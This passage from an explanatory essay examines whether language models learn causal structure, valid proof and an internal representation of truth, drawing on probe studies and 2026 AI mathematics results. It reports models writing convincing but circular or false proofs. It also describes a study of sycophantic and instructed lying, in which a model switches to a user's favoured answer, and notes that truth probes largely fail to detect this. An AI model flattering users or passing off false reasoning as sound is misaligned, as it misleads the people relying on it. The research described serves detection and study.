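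Another result from the same study gives more support to the idea of an internal board. When Vafa and colleagues trained the transformers to judge whether black or white had more discs, the one already trained on Othello was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for the one without that training. The Othello-trained model had learned a good deal about the board from predicting moves, but mainly the parts that determine which moves are legal.

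The Othello and orbit results conflict less than they first appear to. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that a model learns a distinction only if it improves the model's predictions. Othello-GPT has to track the colour of each disc because colour affects which moves are legal, whereas a model of orbits does not need to track a planet's mass, which hardly affects the planet's next position. Othello is also an unusually favourable case, because the list of moves completely determines the board. The records of the invented town do not determine whether ice cream causes drownings, so a model could not work this out even by tracking every detail of them.

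### What robust agents must have learned

A model might still need to learn the causes to cope with changed circumstances. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a result of this kind for an agent that makes a decision after seeing some facts about its environment. The agent's regret is the difference between the result it gets on average and the best it could have got. If its regret stays low across a large enough set of interventions on the environment, its decisions alone are enough to reconstruct an approximate causal model of that environment.

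The proof looks for the points at which the best decision changes. Suppose a hospital manager in the invented town calls in extra staff whenever the probability of high drownings is above 60%. On a day that will certainly be hot, the probability is 0.8, so she calls them. Now tell her that the council may close the beaches, which would keep drownings low, and raise the chance of closure until she changes her mind. She does so when

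0.8 × (1 − chance of closure) = 0.6

which happens at a 25% chance. An observer who knows her 60% rule and sees her switch at 25% can calculate 0.6/0.75 = 0.8, the probability of high drownings when the weather is hot. With enough combinations of interventions, an observer can recover all the direct and indirect causes of the outcome the agent cares about, along with their probabilities.

The theorem has several conditions. The decision must not affect the circumstances that determine its payoff. For example, calling in staff doesn't change the number of drownings. The best decision must depend on how the environment behaves. Richens and Everitt also exclude a few finely tuned environments in which a cause has no effect on the average outcome. The agent must know which intervention has taken place. Most importantly, it must keep its regret low after interventions on every relevant variable,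 including variables it can't observe, and after random mixtures of those interventions. If its decisions fall slightly short of the best ones, the reconstructed causal model is slightly wrong, with errors that grow in proportion to the regret.

Next-token training meets the theorem's easier conditions. A prediction doesn't change the training text, and the best prediction depends on the kind of text. But the loss measures performance on the text developers collected, not on the text that would exist after every possible intervention. A model could predict the town's records perfectly and still wrongly predict that banning ice cream would prevent drownings. The theorem assumes an agent that is already robust, and Richens and Everitt point out that no training can produce one if the data don't determine the causal structure.

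Training text comes from many countries and periods, so it reflects many changes of circumstances. Richens and Everitt argue that training across many environments gives an agent an incentive to learn causes, and they expect an agent that copes with fewer changes to contain a less complete causal model. Large language models plausibly have a partial causal model of this kind. But a text predictor has to model the causes of what people write, including mistakes such as the belief that humans have 48 chromosomes.

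A theorem in *General agents contain world models* (2025) shows that an agent which optimises only its immediate result need not learn how its actions change the world. This is only loosely similar to training a language model with a loss that scores one token at a time, because a model in training does not act on anything.

### Learning from other people's experiments

The causal hierarchy theorem applies to data from passive observation, but much scientific text describes experiments, such as those in which researchers gave one group a drug and another a placebo. If enough towns had tried handing out ice-cream vouchers and reported their drownings, a model would have to learn the probability 0.50 to predict the reports. This would be an ordinary conditional probability about text that happened to equal P(high drownings | do(high sales)) in the world.

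Zečević and colleagues could call that another case of parroting. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023), Lampinen, Chan and colleagues therefore tested whether a model that only watches experiments can later discover causal links that were absent from its training data. They created systems of five variables, A to E, with different causal links each time. An expert program changed each variable in turn, observed the effects, and then used the results to maximize a chosen variable. The researchers trained a transformer only to predict the expert's actions.

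In the training data, D never affected E, even indirectly, but in the hardest test, changing D was the best way to increase E. The learner ran its own experiments, discovered the link and scored close to the maximum. Its choices matched the expert's significantly better than correlation-based rules did, and better than repeating whichever action had given the highest value. In a version with ten variables, it also learned to experiment only on the five that a cue marked as relevant, even when it had never seen the expert test that combination.

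Lampinen and colleagues then tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights trained only to predict text. The task involved objects that differed in colour, shape and texture. One of these features decided which object earned a reward, and the model could find out which feature it was by changing an object and picking it. The prompt contained four worked examples, in which only two of the three features, such as colour and shape, ever decided the reward. Chinchilla could then solve cases where the third feature mattered, but only if the examples included explanations or written-out reasoning. The researchers had selected the examples for how well they worked on the two familiar features, so an ordinary prompt might do worse.

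Explanations had an even stronger effect in an experiment where every rewarded object was unique in colour, shape and texture at once, so the rewards could not identify which feature was the cause. Learners that also had to predict explanations mentioning shape later chose the object with the unique shape, and those trained with explanations about texture chose by texture. This is encouraging for models trained on human writing, which is full of explanations. But nothing else in the data favoured one feature over another, so a false explanation would presumably have influenced the learners' choices as much as a true one.

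The experiments leave out much of what makes causes hard to find. The systems were small and had no feedback loops, the set of possible experiments was fixed, and the expert behaved optimally or nearly so. Published research, by contrast, includes badly designed studies and results that fail to replicate. Lampinen and colleagues do not claim that models learn as well by watching as by acting, and they expect models that also learn from their own actions to handle causes more reliably.

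In the five-variable systems, the learner also needed to intervene in the new system during the test, because observing it was not enough. Passive training had taught the learner how to find causes, but not what the causes were in a system it had never seen. A model with access to a laboratory or a simulator might use this method, but a chatbot that has to say from memory what an untested drug will do has no experiment to learn from.

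## Valid reasoning and text that only resembles it

Readers can check a mathematical proof from the text alone, so a model that has read many proofs has a better chance of learning valid reasoning than of learning what an untested drug does. In *Anti-Slop Interventions?* (February 2025), Demski described trying to use models for his own mathematical research. When he gave them a technical problem, they would return an argument that looked plausible at first glance but assumed in one step what it was supposed to prove. Claude 3.5 was the first model whose proofs fooled him for a while. OpenAI's o1 seemed better to him in the sense that its proofs were more convincing and he took longer to find their flaws.

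### A proof that assumes its conclusion

The following argument has the fault Demski describes. It claims that if n² is even, for a whole number n, then n is even.

1. Suppose n² is even. Then n² = 2k for some whole number k.
2. Since 2 divides n², we can write n = 2m for some whole number m.
3. Then 2k = 4m², so k = 2m², which is a whole number, as required.
4. Therefore n = 2m is even.

The claim is true and the algebra in line 3 is correct. But "n = 2m" is what "n is even" means, so line 2 assumes the conclusion. Line 2 also differs by only one symbol from "Since 2 divides n, we can write n = 2m", which is a correct step in many proofs.

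Replacing 2 with 4 throughout the circular argument exposes its fault. The argument then "proves" that if 4 divides n², 4 divides n. That is false, since 4 divides 2² but not 2, yet every line reads as well as before. A valid proof of the original claim starts from an odd number, n = 2m + 1. Its square is 4m² + 4m + 1, which is odd, so n² can be even only if n is. Unlike the circular argument, this proof fails when 2 is replaced with 4, as it should for a false claim. A number that 4 does not divide may have the form 4m + 2, and 4 divides its square, 16m² + 16m + 4.

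Demski would have predicted that a model attempting a proof beyond its ability would write a series of valid steps, perhaps with a few accidental slips, and never reach the conclusion. He grants that writing valid steps takes more than obeying the rules of logic, because mathematicians leave out steps they consider obvious. But they write most proofs for a fairly broad readership, so a model that can discuss an area's established mathematics should have about the skill it needs. Valid steps are also a strong pattern in the training text. He said he could think of several explanations for what happened instead, but did not know which was right.

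One possible explanation is that reaching the conclusion is an even stronger pattern in proofs than validity. Mathematicians rarely publish failed attempts, so a text that states a theorem and begins a proof almost always ends with the theorem proved. The last line is also easy to predict because it repeats the theorem. A model that cannot find a valid proof still has to continue the text, and the most likely continuation may be a sentence that closely resembles a familiar step. Human raters who prefer finished proofs could strengthen this tendency. This explanation is only a conjecture, since Demski described his experience and did not run an experiment.

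A later test suggests that his experience was not unusual. In early 2026, eleven mathematicians released First Proof, a set of ten research problems whose solutions had never appeared online. According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, the organisers found that leading systems, including GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think, confidently produced proofs for all ten, but only two held up under expert review. If the systems had failed as Demski first expected, most of the other eight attempts would have been visibly unfinished.

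Models can stop without giving an answer, though. The experimental OpenAI model that reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad gave no answer to the sixth problem. Members of the team told Scientific American that they saw this as a major step against hallucination.

### Weak capability or misplaced skill

The reader who told Demski that such output is simply weak capability gave two arguments. First, if an AI's safety ideas sound good but don't work, its ideas for improving AI should fail in the same way, so it could hardly become dangerous by improving itself. Second, an AI that answers "I don't know" also fails to solve the problem, so it should make little difference whether the failure is convincing.

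Demski replied with a story about a developer who tried a tool that builds a whole application from one prompt. After a few simple examples, the developer called it magic. Over the next few hours he lost his enthusiasm and decided that the tool's makers had optimised it for the examples people try first. Demski expected later tools to impress people for days, and then weeks, without becoming much better at unfamiliar problems. He thought an AI could likewise give good advice about the next step in improving itself and bad advice about the long run.

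He also admitted that his position partly depends on "I don't know" being much better than a convincing mistake. That seems right for mathematics, where a researcher who gets no proof keeps looking but one who gets a circular proof may build on it. The critic's reply is stronger when people would go ahead whatever the AI told them, as Demski conceded.

Both expect models to improve quickly at tasks where errors show up quickly. They disagree about whether the improvement will carry over to work that nobody can check for months, so better proofs alone cannot settle the dispute.

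### Training on damaged reasoning

Reasoning models such as o1 write out long workings before answering. Developers can teach a model to do this by training it on another model's workings, so researchers can damage those workings and measure the effect. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained copies of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model with 32 billion weights. The training data was about 4,600 worked solutions to mathematics problems, damaged in different ways. They then averaged each copy's scores on four mathematics benchmarks.

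| Worked solutions in training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 54.2% |
| Correct | 66.3% |
| With wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| With 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| With all digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| With words such as "wait" removed | 63.0% |
| With steps in random order | 56.1% |
| With steps swapped for steps from other solutions | 44.5% |

The paper gives the untrained model's average as 56.7%, but the model's four scores average 54.2%. One of the benchmarks has only 30 problems, so differences of two or three points mean little, but the larger differences are clear. Wrong answers and garbled sums in the training examples lowered the model's score by a few points, whereas shuffling the steps removed nearly all the benefit of the training.

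The shuffled examples are evidence that a model needs more than the look of reasoning, although the paper's title, which states that "structure, not content, is what matters", could suggest otherwise. Each step kept its wording, technical vocabulary and phrases of self-correction, and lost only its connection to the steps before it. Models trained on these examples wrote long answers full of such phrases. More than 92% of the answers opened with a word like "Wait" or "Alternatively", when there was nothing yet to reconsider. Structure, as Li and colleagues use the word, thus includes a good part of what makes an argument valid, namely that each step builds on earlier ones.

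The loss can explain the results for damaged digits. A random replacement leaves the right digit in place one time in ten. With 70% of digits replaced, the right digit still appears about 37% of the time (30% plus 7%), and each of the nine wrong ones about 7%. A model that writes the most probable digit will still be right. When every digit is random, all ten are equally likely, and the model has presumably learned to write numbers at random. This estimate is rough because the earlier digits in a working were damaged too, but it fits Krestnikov's finding that large enough models can discount errors that follow no pattern.

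Qwen could also do arithmetic before this training began. It scored 84.8% on MATH-500, the easiest of the four benchmarks. Training on a few thousand bad examples did not remove that ability, but this does not show that correct arithmetic is unnecessary.

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem of earlier knowledge by training small models, with about 380 million weights, from scratch on mazes. Each maze is a grid of 30 by 30 cells, and the model has to give a path from start to goal. In some training texts, the path came after a trace, which is a record of a search by the standard algorithm A*. A* keeps a list of cells it has reached but not yet explored. It next explores the cell with the smallest sum of the steps taken to reach it and the steps that would remain if there were no walls. The trace names each cell when A* adds it to the list and again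 when A* explores it. A program can check a trace line by line and reject it if, for example, it runs through a wall.

The researchers also made a swapped version of the data, in which each maze kept its correct path but was paired with the trace from a different maze. They used two families of mazes, one with branching corridors and no loops and one resembling caves. The table shows results on new mazes from the same family as the training data.

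| Maze family and traces in training | Mazes solved | Valid trace, when solved |
|---|---|---|
| Corridors, own traces | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| Corridors, swapped traces | 83.3% | 0% |
| Caves, own traces | 56.2% | 81.1% |
| Caves, swapped traces | 89.1% | 0% |

A model trained on corridor mazes with paths but no traces solved only 10% of mazes. Traces therefore helped a lot, and irrelevant traces helped at least as much as real ones. Further training that rewarded only correct paths raised the share of mazes solved by the cave model with real traces from 56% to 89%, while its share of valid traces fell from 81% to 43%.

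Valmeekam and colleagues write that a model trained on real traces "internalizes the style of the algorithm without acquiring its underlying mechanisms". This is premise 3 almost word for word, but it overstates the result for familiar mazes. A score of 97.7% is high because a single error makes a trace invalid, and traces often run to thousands of tokens.

Harder mazes provide stronger evidence. The researchers trained another model on corridor mazes with traces of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens. On new mazes in that range, 87.9% of its correct paths came with a valid trace. On mazes needing 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, the model found a correct path only 16% of the time, and 51.8% of those paths came with a valid trace. Longer traces allow more errors, but if the error rate per token had stayed the same, the share with a valid trace would have fallen only to about 78%. The model had learned an imitation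 of A* that works well on mazes like those it was trained on and gets worse as the searches get larger.

It is less clear how the swapped traces help a model. They don't show where the walls are in the maze it has to solve. The model might learn general facts about grids from them, or writing them might give it more steps of computation before it commits to a path. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes earlier research in which models did well after writing strings of dots in place of readable reasoning. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), a position paper from the same laboratory as the maze study, suggests that a consistent pattern in the training data may matter more than the meaning of the tokens.

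Another result suggests that models do use the content of a trace when it is reliable. Valmeekam and colleagues varied the share of swapped traces in the training data. Accuracy fell when they swapped a few and recovered as the share approached 100%. If the model ignored the content of traces, swapping a few should not have lowered accuracy. It seems more likely that the model relies on traces when they usually match the maze, loses accuracy when some do not, and learns another method when none do.

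The experiments show that a model can reach correct answers without valid steps, not that valid steps are useless. A correct answer is therefore poor evidence that the steps before it are valid. This hardly matters for a maze, because anyone can check the path on its own, but it matters for a proof, because the steps are the answer.

Every researcher who spoke to Quanta Magazine acknowledged that results from small models may not carry over to the largest ones. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, who was scornful of such critical studies, said that a well-known set of results from Apple reflected a quirk of now-obsolete models, and that OpenAI's model reasons "like a human would". He cited the reasoning OpenAI had released for its disproof of a famous geometry conjecture in May 2026. But the released text was a summary that two experts rewrote with the help of another model, so outsiders cannot check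 whether the original reasoning was valid.

### AI-written proofs in 2026

A computer can check every step of a finished proof if it is written in a programming language such as Lean. When a colleague predicted in 2025 that the next model's errors would be too subtle for Demski to find, Demski answered that he could always ask the model for a machine-checkable version and count it as a failure if the model didn't provide one. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results that each solved, or made substantial progress on, a long-standing open problem. Quartz (2026) reports that the model behind them was Astra and that all ten came with proofs in Lean.

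On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* describes 372 families of related results from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems. About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof. OpenAI warned that some of the others could contain errors.

The warning proved justified within a day. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a wrong sign invalidated one manuscript's central argument and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI revised fourteen more. It said its own audit had found the problems, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos*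 (2026) credits outside experts.

Nobody yet knows how many errors remain. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the proofs to be correct or repairable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the majority, which have no Lean proof. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his own field, number theory. He thought seven were relevant, and found that only one had been formally verified.

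Several readers complained that the manuscripts were badly written, nearly the opposite of Demski's complaint. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI garbage and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee describes a senior colleague who could not understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. Some of these papers may well be correct, so a mathematician who judged by style would have trusted the circular proofs of 2024 and probably rejected a few valid ones in 2026.

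Even so, these results rule out the strongest form of premise 3 for mathematics, which holds that models only ever imitate the look of a proof. Next-token prediction alone does not explain the results, because developers of reasoning models also reward answers that a program can check. The results fit both positions in the 2025 exchange, since the critic expected ordinary progress to fix the problem of false proofs and Demski expected progress wherever errors are discovered quickly.

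The release cannot show how often the model still writes convincing false proofs, because OpenAI published only what it considered successes. Thousands of problems went unsolved, and Sutherland has asked OpenAI to publish those too. If the model usually reported failure on them, Demski's puzzle would be close to solved. But it may usually have written a finished proof that OpenAI then rejected, in which case the tendency he noticed would remain, hidden by OpenAI's selection. According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, OpenAI says nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. Sutherland advises treating this as unverified until others can run the model.

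### What a proof checker settles

Lean accepts a step only if its rules allow that step, given the definitions, the axioms and what the proof has already established, however persuasive the wording. Lean would reject line 2 of the circular proof unless the proof included a separate argument that 2 divides n. Authors can write "sorry" in place of a missing step, but the ten August proofs contain no such gaps. Lean therefore checks inferential validity far more reliably than a human referee can.

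A reader still has to check that the formal statement means what the author says it means. In Lean's standard library, for example, 3 − 5 equals 0 for natural numbers, and dividing by zero gives 0. A theorem can therefore look like the one in the textbook but mean something different.

The formal proof may also differ from the written one. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, with a paper and a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that they do not match. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution. OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. Lean's check then covers only the proof in the code, and mathematicians who want to learn from the readable paper have to verify it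 themselves.

Outside mathematics, the greater limitation is that Lean doesn't check whether its axioms are true. Given the false axiom that all diabetes drugs are injected, Lean would accept a proof of the false conclusion that metformin is injected. Rewarding a model for passing such checks would train it to reason validly from the premises it is given, whether or not they are true.

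## Whether models represent truth apart from style

A proof checker cannot supply true premises, but the model itself might. A model that writes "all diabetes drugs are injected" may still represent internally that the claim is false, and developers could try to detect this. According to Premise 4, they cannot count on doing so, because whatever a model represents of truth is either not separate from style or has too little influence on what the model writes.

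### How a probe works

Researchers look for such signs with probes, the small classifiers that earlier experiments used on Alpaca and Othello-GPT. Llama-3.1-8B processes text in 32 layers, and at each layer it computes 4,096 numbers for every token. To build a truth probe, researchers run statements through the model that they know to be true or false, such as "The city of Paris is in France". For each statement they save the numbers from one layer at the final token, which can carry information from the whole sentence. They then look for 4,096 weights, w, that make the score

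score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₄₀₉₆h₄₀₉₆

high for true statements and low for false ones, where h stands for the saved numbers. This list of weights is the truth direction. The simplest way to get one is to average the activations of the true statements and subtract the average for the false ones. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, instead adjusts the weights until the scores predict the labels as well as possible. The probe then has to score statements that played no part in choosing the weights.

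The usual measure of a probe's success is its AUROC, the probability that it gives a random true statement a higher score than a random false one. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. A value near 0 means the probe separates the two groups but scores the false statements higher.

A high AUROC shows that something in the activations correlates with the labels. The correlate could be any property that most of the true statements share and most of the false ones lack.

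| What a probe may track instead of truth | Statement that would expose the difference |
|---|---|
| How plausible a claim sounds | "A day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there" (true, but sounds false) |
| What many people believe | "Coughing can stop a heart attack" (false, but popular) |
| What the author believes or intends | A true sentence from a character who is trying to lie |
| Polarity, meaning whether a sentence is affirmative or negated | "The city of Paris is not in Australia" (true, but negated) |
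| Resemblance to the training text | A true sentence in very unusual wording |

Probe experiments have more trouble separating truth from expert consensus. Researchers take their labels from reference works, so experts accept nearly every statement labelled "true". A biologist building a probe in 1950 would have labelled the false statement "Humans have 48 chromosomes" as true, and a successful probe would have classified it as true. At best, then, probe experiments can show that a model represents what informed people accept, however it is worded. That would still refute the half of premise 4 about style.

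### The first truth directions

An influential early method used no labels at all. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, started from the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. They answered each question once with "Yes" and once with "No", and trained a probe to give both versions a probability of being true. The probe had to minimise

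loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + [the smaller of p(yes) and p(no)]²

averaged over all questions. The first term penalises pairs of probabilities that do not add up to 1. The second penalises a probe that avoids the problem by giving everything a probability of 0.5. A probe that gives the two versions 0.9 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, whereas one that gives both 0.5 has a loss of 0.25.

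Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that features unrelated to truth can satisfy this loss just as well. For example, a classifier has zero loss if it gives "Yes" a probability of 1 and "No" a probability of 0 whenever the question has an even number of letters, and does the opposite for all other questions. In their experiments, unsupervised methods tended to find whichever feature was most prominent in the activations. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that the original method removes the most obvious difference within each pair, which is the "Yes" or "No" wording, but the next most prominent feature need not be knowledge either. Farquhar and colleagues expect later unsupervised methods to have similar problems, such as distinguishing a model's knowledge from that of a character it is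 simulating.

Labels help with this problem because they specify what the probe should find. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) used simple labelled statements and concluded that large enough models represent truth linearly, along a direction like the one above. The directions they found carried over to new topics and sentence structures. Marks and Tegmark also gave evidence that the relevant activations causally affect a model's output.

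A few months earlier, in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann had found that similar probes, which another team had trained on affirmative statements, failed on negated sentences. A probe that tracks truth should work on negated sentences without separate training.

### Negation, counting and instructions

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) looked for the source of this failure in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* by training a probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The probes worked almost perfectly from layer 4 on affirmative statements about cities. On negated statements, the same probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, so they scored "The city of Paris is not in Australia" as false. A probe would do this if it tracked only whether the city and the country belong together. The toy network of Ravfogel and colleagues, which detected a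 mismatch between a country and a capital, would presumably have made the same mistake.

From the middle layers on, probes trained on affirmative statements also worked on negated ones. Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variation in the activations depended on whether the statement was affirmative or negated. At layer 7, a direction that reverses under negation explained about 38% of this variation, and a direction that does not reverse explained about 10%. The two were equal at layer 12, and the second explained more in later layers. The model thus seems to compute something closer to truth in its later layers, and a researcher who probes an earlier layer will find a surface feature that still scores very well in testing.

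Their probes did worse on statements that require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe trained on five-city lists reached 0.82. A probe trained on sums with two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three.

These failures are weaker evidence for premise 4 than the failure on negation. Poulis and colleagues did not check whether the models could judge the harder statements. A model of this size may not compute whether "(37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13" is true in a single pass over the text, in which case a probe could not find the answer in its activations. The counting result is harder to explain this way, because one probe's 0.82 shows that the activations contained useful information that the other probe missed.

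The truth direction also depended on the instructions. When the researchers put "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact, the direction was almost at right angles to the one without the question. But the question also made some probes more general. A probe trained on sums with two operations transferred poorly to simple facts alone, but its average AUROC on them was 0.96 when the question was added. Asking for a judgement may therefore lead a model to represent correctness more uniformly across subjects. The four models in the study had between 2 and 9 billion weights, so the pattern may not hold for much larger ones.

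### Different kinds of truth and lying

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, used a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and five kinds of statement:

- true by definition ("A triangle has three sides")
- facts about the world ("Water boils at 100°C at sea level")
- logical inferences
- facts within a story ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor")
- descriptions of behaviour that people generally consider right or wrong

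Probes trained on any one kind had an AUROC above 0.95 on new statements of that kind and also worked well on the other four. This counts against the idea that a model has only separate, shallow cues for each subject. However, the probes also succeeded with fiction. The statement about carrying a ring to Mordor describes something that never happened, so a direction that treats it like the one about boiling water may track agreement with an established account rather than with the world.

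The same probes almost completely failed on two kinds of lying, with an AUROC of about 0.55. One was sycophantic lying, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. Ying and colleagues asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked again with a note in which the user favoured a particular answer and claimed, for example, to have a PhD in mathematics. They counted a switch to the user's answer as a lie. But the model may sometimes have been deferring to someone who seemed better informed. A truth probe should not flag a sincere change of mind, so part of the failure may come from how the researchers defined lying.

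For the other kind, they told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person and then presented true and false statements. They counted the true statements as lies, because these went against the user's request. On this test, a probe that tracked literal truth would score near 0, while one that tracked obedience to the instruction would score near 1. A score near 0.55 fits neither, so the instruction seems to have disrupted the signal the probes relied on.

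A probe trained on all the datasets together did about as well on each as the best probe trained on a single dataset. Ying and colleagues conclude that general truth directions exist alongside more specialised ones, and that probes trained on one domain fail to find them. This is weaker evidence for a single concept of truth than it seems, because a model with entirely separate directions for facts, fiction and flattery could give the same result. The sum of the three directions would work on all three domains, since a statement would produce a strong signal along one direction and mostly noise along the others. Ying and colleagues suggest that their general directions may be such combinations, and they warn that even broadly trained detectors may miss new kinds of deception.

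The study also reports an R² of 0.98, which is not the accuracy of any probe. It measures how well the similarity of two probes predicts the performance of one on the other's data. For probe directions a and b, the similarity is

similarity = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb)

where Σ records how the activations vary across the test statements. This formula gives the correlation between the two probes' scores on those statements. If one probe already separates them almost perfectly, another whose scores correlate strongly with it will usually do well too, so the close relationship is not very surprising. Ordinary cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between the two directions, had an R² of just 0.56. It gives equal weight to thousands of dimensions along which the activations barely vary.

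This is a reason for caution about *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026). The paper reports that directions for science questions, school biology and TruthfulQA were nearly at right angles in most of the five small models tested, and infers that models store different kinds of correctness separately. Its transfer results support this inference better than the angles do. A direction based on 50 science questions raised accuracy on TruthfulQA by 5 to 13 percentage points, whereas one based on 50 TruthfulQA questions raised it by 38 to 52.

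With that second direction, the models picked the true answer from a list 72% to 81% of the time, compared with 29% to 40% when the researchers took the answer the model rated most probable. The models may have had the right answers without using them. But the direction may instead have picked up patterns that true answers in TruthfulQA share, such as rejecting a false assumption in the question. The benefit disappeared when the form of the answers changed. Armstrong and colleagues had a model write five answers to each trivia question and used the science direction to choose among them. Accuracy fell by 0.7 points, although perfect choices would have raised it by 10.7.

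### Changing the wording or the style

*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of wording more directly, by making superficial changes to statements and measuring how well probes could still tell the true ones from the false ones. The probes did worse with every probing method and model family tested. The representations were no more robust on benchmarks where a model usually answered correctly. Haller and colleagues conclude that models' representations of truth depend partly on how much a statement resembles the training data. The probes failed Demski's standard that a factual answer should stay the same when someone rewords the text.

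This is probably the best evidence for the half of premise 4 that concerns style. But some of the changes may have made the statements harder for the models to understand, and a model that misunderstands a statement can misjudge it without confusing truth with style.

In *Balancing Stylization and Truth via Disentangled Representation Steering*, Shen, Sun and colleagues (2025) changed a model's style by steering, which means adding a direction to the model's activations while it writes. They took pairs of answers with the same content, one in ordinary English and one in Shakespeare's style, and calculated how the activations of Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat differed between them. Adding the resulting direction made the model write like Shakespeare but also made its answers less truthful. When asked which birds can add numbers as well as humans can, the steered model replied in garbled archaic English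 that feathered fowls can.

The researchers traced the problem to attention heads, the parts of a network that move information between tokens. In heads that were sensitive to both style and truth, the two directions overlapped, so a push towards Shakespeare also moved the activations along the truth direction. Their method, StyliTruth, removes the overlap. If s is a style direction of length 1 and t is the truth direction, the corrected truth direction is

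t′ = t − (t · s) × s

which is at right angles to s. The full method does this for several style directions at once and adjusts the strength of the push for each token.

A second experiment used the style of *Dream of the Red Chamber*, a classic Chinese novel. With the correction, 50% of the steered model's answers were both truthful and informative, compared with 32% without it. For Shakespeare, StyliTruth scored 39% and the best rival method 33%. All these scores are multiples of 1/72, so the test probably had 72 questions and the two methods differed by four answers on Shakespeare. The comparison includes no unsteered model, so it is unclear how much the style reduced truthfulness and how much of that loss the correction reversed. A language model judged the answers, and it may have been less accurate on archaic prose.

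The experiment supports premise 4 because changing the style of a model's answers also changed how true they were. It also suggests a remedy, since the researchers could at least partly separate the two in a finished model. But the experiment used Shakespeare's English, which is very different from the style of a medical journal. None of these studies compared true and false claims in expert and plain wording, as the four sentences about insulin do, so they do not establish how much expert style affects a model's internal judgement.

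### Truth from two probabilities

Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, tried to remove the effect of wording without using activations. They calculated how probable a statement is after a prompt that describes it as factual and after one that describes it as non-factual. By Bayes' rule, if true and false statements are equally common,

log odds that the statement is true = log p(statement | factual) − log p(statement | non-factual)

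Suppose the expert sentence about insulin has a log probability of −40 after the first prompt and −41.5 after the second. The difference is 1.5, which corresponds to a probability of 82% that the sentence is true. The plain sentence might have log probabilities of −30 and −31.5. It is much more probable as a piece of text, but the difference, and therefore the verdict, is the same. (The actual method also adjusts for length and averages over five pairs of prompts.)

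The researchers tested 12 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, on short statements in eight languages. The table shows average AUROC.

| Method | English | Hindi | All eight languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the statement alone | 0.725 | 0.550 | 0.644 |
| Asking the model whether the statement is true | 0.744 | 0.640 | 0.694 |
| Factual prompt compared with non-factual prompt | 0.778 | 0.581 | 0.689 |

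In English, the probability of the statement alone, which measures something close to plausibility, already achieves most of what the method does. The comparison adds about five points, which is a real improvement, but overall the method is no better than asking the model directly. The comparison also cancels out the effect of wording only if the wording is equally likely after both prompts. If a model associates technical prose with factual statements, it would give the expert sentence extra probability after the factual prompt, and expert style would again count as evidence of truth.

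Every statement appeared in all eight languages, so the gap between English and Hindi cannot come from the claims themselves. Srey and colleagues trained Qwen-3.5-4B to give Hindi statements the same difference in log probability as their English translations. Its AUROC on new Hindi statements rose from 0.57 to 0.71, although the training did not use labels showing which Hindi statements were true. The model seems to have had relevant knowledge that it could apply more easily in English than in Hindi.

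### Information a model has and information it uses

Even an accurate probe does not prove that the model uses the information the probe detects. Researchers settled whether Othello-GPT uses its internal representation of the board by altering that representation and checking whether the model's predicted moves changed. The equivalent test for truth is steering, which means shifting the model's activations along the direction the probe found and checking whether its outputs change.

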